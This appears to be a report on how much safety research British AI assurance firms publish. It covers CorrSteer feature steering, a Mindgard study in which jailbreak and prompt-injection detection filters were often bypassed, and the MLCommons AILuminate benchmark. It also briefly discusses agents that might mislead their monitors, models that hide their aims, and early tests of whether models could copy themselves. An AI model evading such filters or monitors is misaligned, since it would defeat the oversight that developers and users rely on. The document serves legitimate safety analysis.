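Holistic AI's best candidate for safety research is the method in *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). All three authors list the company and University College London as affiliations. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and the code is public.

The method starts from features that sparse autoencoders have found in a language model, such as one for refusing a request. Steering means strengthening chosen features while the model writes. To choose them, the researchers run the model on many tasks and record how active each feature is during the answer (*z*) and whether the answer was good (*y*). They then calculate the correlation for each feature *i*:

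*r*ᵢ = Cov(*z*ᵢ, *y*) / √(Var(*z*ᵢ) × Var(*y*))

A value near 1 means that the feature is active mainly when the model succeeds. The software selects features with high positive correlations and adds them to the model's internal activity *x* as it writes:

*x*′ = *x* + Σ *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the direction that represents the feature inside the model, and *c*ᵢ is the feature's average activity in good answers. The software therefore strengthens each feature by about that average.

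Correlation can pick the wrong features. For example, a feature for apologetic phrases may be active whenever the model refuses a request but have no influence on the decision to refuse. One version of the method therefore tests the selected features and keeps only those that improve the results.

The researchers tested the method on a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The share of harmful requests it refused in one test set rose from 46.6% to 73.8%, and its score on a test for needless refusals hardly changed. On a test of general knowledge, steering was about as accurate as retraining the model (55.5% against 55.8%). Of the answers that changed, 21% became wrong after steering, compared with 41% after retraining.

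However, the 73.8% comes from a version that skips the check on each feature. The version with the check averaged 66.1% and varied widely between runs. The check helped on a larger model with 8 billion parameters, so its benefit may depend on the model. Steering can also worsen performance on other tasks. The version that did best on harmful requests lowered the average score on a set of mathematics problems from 54% to 40%, again with large differences between runs.

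*CorrSteer* still counts as safety research, because it offers a new, checkable way to change how a model behaves. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a closed model couldn't use it. No one has shown that it works on a frontier model, or on a model that hides its aims rather than one that answers harmful questions.

Holistic AI's work on agents has also begun to be cited. *Annotrace* (2026), a tool for labelling each step an agent takes, cites the company's AgentGraph, which turns records of those steps into diagrams. Researchers could use such tools to find where an agent started to go wrong, whether through incompetence or deliberate misbehaviour.

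### Mindgard's paper on security filters

Mindgard's papers are harder to count because the company shares people with Lancaster University, and a search for its name would miss papers they sign only as university researchers. Mindgard has at least one paper from 2025, and one of that paper's co-authors led at least one related paper in 2023.

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six products that screen messages for attacks before they reach a language model, including products from Microsoft and Meta. Four of the five authors list both Mindgard and Lancaster as affiliations, and the fifth lists only Lancaster. They used 554 known attacks and found that attackers could often get past the filters. They began informing the companies in February 2024, finished in April 2025, and published with everyone's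 agreement.

The paper gives enough detail for others to check its finding, which matters to any developer that relies on such filters to prevent misuse. The finding may also matter for misaligned AI, since some proposals for controlling AI agents depend on a smaller model that checks their messages and flags suspicious ones. But the researchers tested filters against human attackers, so agents that try to mislead their monitors would need a separate study.

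The 2023 paper has had some influence on security research. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of threats and defences, describes that paper's method for imitating a model by collecting its answers. Mindgard also publishes reports of software flaws, though their main readers are the people who have to fix that software.

### Advai's contract with the Frontier AI Taskforce

Advai has hardly any visible research. Its list of public mentions has 30 entries from July 2022 to December 2025, and none announces a research paper. Eight are case studies for a government collection of assurance techniques, which can help a buyer choose a method. Advai also has a journal on its website, but mostly uses it for commentary, such as an article on Apple's faulty AI news summaries.

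Advai's most important link to frontier safety is a contract from October 2023 with the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British government team that later became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government hired Gryphon Scientific and the London company Faculty at the same time. According to the announcement, reproduced in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), the contracts would examine how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields, and "risks around current safeguards". Advai probably worked on the safeguards, because Carruthers (2023), in *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*, describes a search for weaknesses in large language models and what they would mean for security.

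The findings were meant for presentations and discussions at the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November, about two weeks after the announcement. Advai may have started earlier, but this looks more like a quick piece of work for officials than a long research project. In its announcement, Advai didn't name the models, give the price or mention a planned report. Officials may have learned something valuable, but no public report from the contract seems to exist for outside researchers to check or build on.

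The Taskforce also needed outside help much more in 2023 than its successor, AISI, does now. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the whole department had one researcher working on frontier AI when the team's chair arrived that June. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Advai hoped for "an enduring relationship" with the Taskforce, but a small company has less to offer a client that can do most of the testing itself.

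### A shared benchmark

Advai also contributed to an AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops common tests for AI. In *Damian Ruck contributes to new AI Safety benchmark*, Carruthers (2024) says that Ruck, who worked at Advai, drew on the company's projects, but doesn't explain which part of the benchmark those projects helped produce.

The first version, 0.5, appeared in April 2024. It had 43,090 test prompts made from templates and covered seven of 13 planned kinds of hazard. It dealt only with an adult chatting in English to a general-purpose assistant. Its makers tried it on more than a dozen openly available models but warned against using it to judge whether a system was safe.

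*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the first full version of the benchmark. It covers 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and bad medical advice, and gives each chatbot a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". Developers can practise on one set of prompts, but a hidden set determines the grade, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. Specialised language models judge the answers, and people check a small percentage of their judgements.

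The benchmark tests only one message and one reply at a time, so it would miss a user who leads a chatbot into unsafe replies over a long conversation. It would also miss an agent that replies politely and then misuses its tools. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover longer conversations and say that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

None of the paper's many contributors lists Advai, Holistic AI, Mindgard or Faculty as an affiliation. Other commercial testers, including PRISM Eval, did take part, so companies were able to contribute. The working group was open to anyone, but volunteers led its eight teams, which is a lot to ask of a small firm. Advai contributed to the early version, but its involvement doesn't appear to have continued into the version that developers would use.

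### Who gets into frontier models

Most frontier developers let anyone pay to send messages to their released models. This access is enough to test safeguards, and Holistic AI needed no more to red-team Claude and Grok. Studying a model before release, or looking inside it, usually requires the developer's consent. *CorrSteer* used small models whose internals are public, and Hackett and colleagues placed the filters in front of GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

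| Organisation | Type | Known access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Government institute | Priority access to leading models |
| METR | Non-profit | Tests for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, by 2023 |
| Faculty | Company, now part of Accenture | Safety adviser to OpenAI and other developers; details not public |
| Advai | Company | Government contract to study language models; access not public |
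| Holistic AI and Mindgard | Companies | Published tests of released models |

METR was still called ARC Evals when it ran those early tests of whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The Frontier AI Taskforce chose it as one of its first partners. Most of the others were also non-profits, but one was the cybersecurity consultancy Trail of Bits. The leading developers had promised "deep model access" to the Taskforce's own researchers, so its contractors presumably depended on the government for any access beyond ordinary use.

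METR has since published research on the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own, and AISI publishes a report on trends in frontier AI. Both publications are meant for readers outside the organisations that produce them. When a company tests a model for a developer, the developer is the customer and may be the only reader of the results.

Developers often credit outside testers in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Such a credit would be good evidence that a British company had worked on a frontier model. Companies usually advertise these credits, but Advai mentions none in the 30 entries on its list. It may still have tested a frontier model under a confidential contract.

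### Faculty and its new owner

Faculty is the London company with the clearest commercial link to frontier developers. It has built AI systems for government and business since 2014, including an early warning system for the National Health Service during the Covid-19 pandemic. It also advises OpenAI and other frontier developers on safety, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* (2026). Faculty also had a 2023 contract from the Taskforce, so both the government and the companies the government was examining have paid it for safety work.

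The multinational consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Pulse 2.0's *Accenture Completes Acquisition Of Faculty To Expand AI Capabilities* confirms that the sale went through and that more than 400 AI specialists moved to Accenture. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, became Accenture's chief technology officer.

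The sale to Accenture gives Faculty's safety team access to far more customers. It also makes independence harder to claim, because Accenture earns money by installing AI systems. If the team checks a system that Accenture built for a bank, that is no longer third-party assurance. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, told Outsource Accelerator that the company wanted to lead in the "safe, widespread adoption of AI". A consultancy can sincerely want both safety and widespread adoption, but it would lose money if a test delayed a client's project.

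Faculty's history shows that frontier developers will pay a London company for help with safety, but not how much they paid or whether the work produced anything other researchers could use. Faculty also had many other sources of income, so safety work may have been a small part of the business.

### Why so little reaches safety researchers

Confidentiality is the most obvious explanation for why Advai, which has the most secretive customers, has the fewest publications. The Ministry of Defence has good reason to hide the weaknesses of its drones. But Advai also does civilian work, including a method for comparing identity-verification services that it advertises as "world-first", and its list of public mentions includes no paper on that method. Secrecy about weapons can't explain the omission, although a commercial client may have insisted on confidentiality.

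Confidentiality explains much less about what Mindgard and Holistic AI publish. Hackett and colleagues published their work, though they had to wait 14 months after first notifying the makers of the filters. Holistic AI's published research mostly avoids the problem by using public models and public text instead of clients' systems.

The companies' lack of frontier developers as customers better explains what they write about. Employers worry about biased hiring tools, and corporate security teams buy filters for their chatbots, so research on these subjects can attract customers. Few of those customers would notice a paper on whether a frontier model can conceal its abilities. But the type of customer doesn't explain how much a company publishes. Holistic AI and Advai both sell mainly to organisations that use AI but don't develop it, yet Holistic AI has two dozen papers and Advai has hardly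 any.

The difference may come from staff time. If a good paper takes two people six months, that is about 9% of a year's work for Mindgard's 11 employees in late 2024 and 5% for Advai's 21 a few months later. For AISI's technical staff, it would be less than 1%. Mindgard and Holistic AI reduce the burden by working with universities. *CorrSteer* and Mindgard's paper on filters list a university affiliation for every author, so people the company didn't pay in full may have done some of the work.

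Advai is not attached to a university, but in May 2024 it arranged to use computers at EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, to test language models. EPCC (2024) said that such tests need "enormous compute" and that the partnership would let researchers at both organisations do "breakthrough research". Advai's later news mentions no paper from the partnership. Even with access to the computers, the company may have had too few people to write up the results.

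Staff time and university partners therefore seem to best explain how much these companies publish, while their customers explain which subjects they publish on. Confidentiality matters most in defence. Faculty could help to separate the effects of staffing, customers and confidentiality, because it had hundreds of employees and frontier developers among its clients. If it also published little about testing those developers' models, the main reason could not be a lack of staff or of frontier customers.

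### Safety work that nobody publishes

A company can make AI safer without publishing anything. If a tester finds that a new model gives dangerous advice and the developer fixes it before release, millions of users benefit. Publishing the weakness too early could help attackers. A company's testing experience can also improve shared standards, such as a benchmark that hundreds of other companies use.

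This is a good reason not to judge a company only by its papers. But private testing isn't safety research, and secrecy makes the companies' claims hard to assess, because outsiders may be unable to tell a tester that prevented a disaster from one that found nothing useful.

Companies could provide better evidence without revealing their attacks. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 4% of a set of requests before an outside test and to 1% of a similar set after repairs, and the tester saw neither set. Over the same period, the rate for a similar model that had no outside test falls from 4% to 3%. The test and repairs would account for roughly two of the three percentage points. A single pair of models could differ by chance, so convincing evidence would require several such comparisons.

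For Advai's work with the Taskforce, it would be enough to publish a short official summary of what Advai found and whether any developer changed a safeguard as a result. Three years later, most of the models involved are probably obsolete, so secrecy should matter less.

Only a shared benchmark's results could show whether it is useful. If it is, models should improve on the hidden prompts as well as the practice ones, and by more than their general ability would predict. Researchers could also compare the grades with complaints and incidents after release. If chatbots graded "Excellent" caused as much harm per conversation as those graded "Poor", the benchmark would be of little use even if the whole industry shared it.
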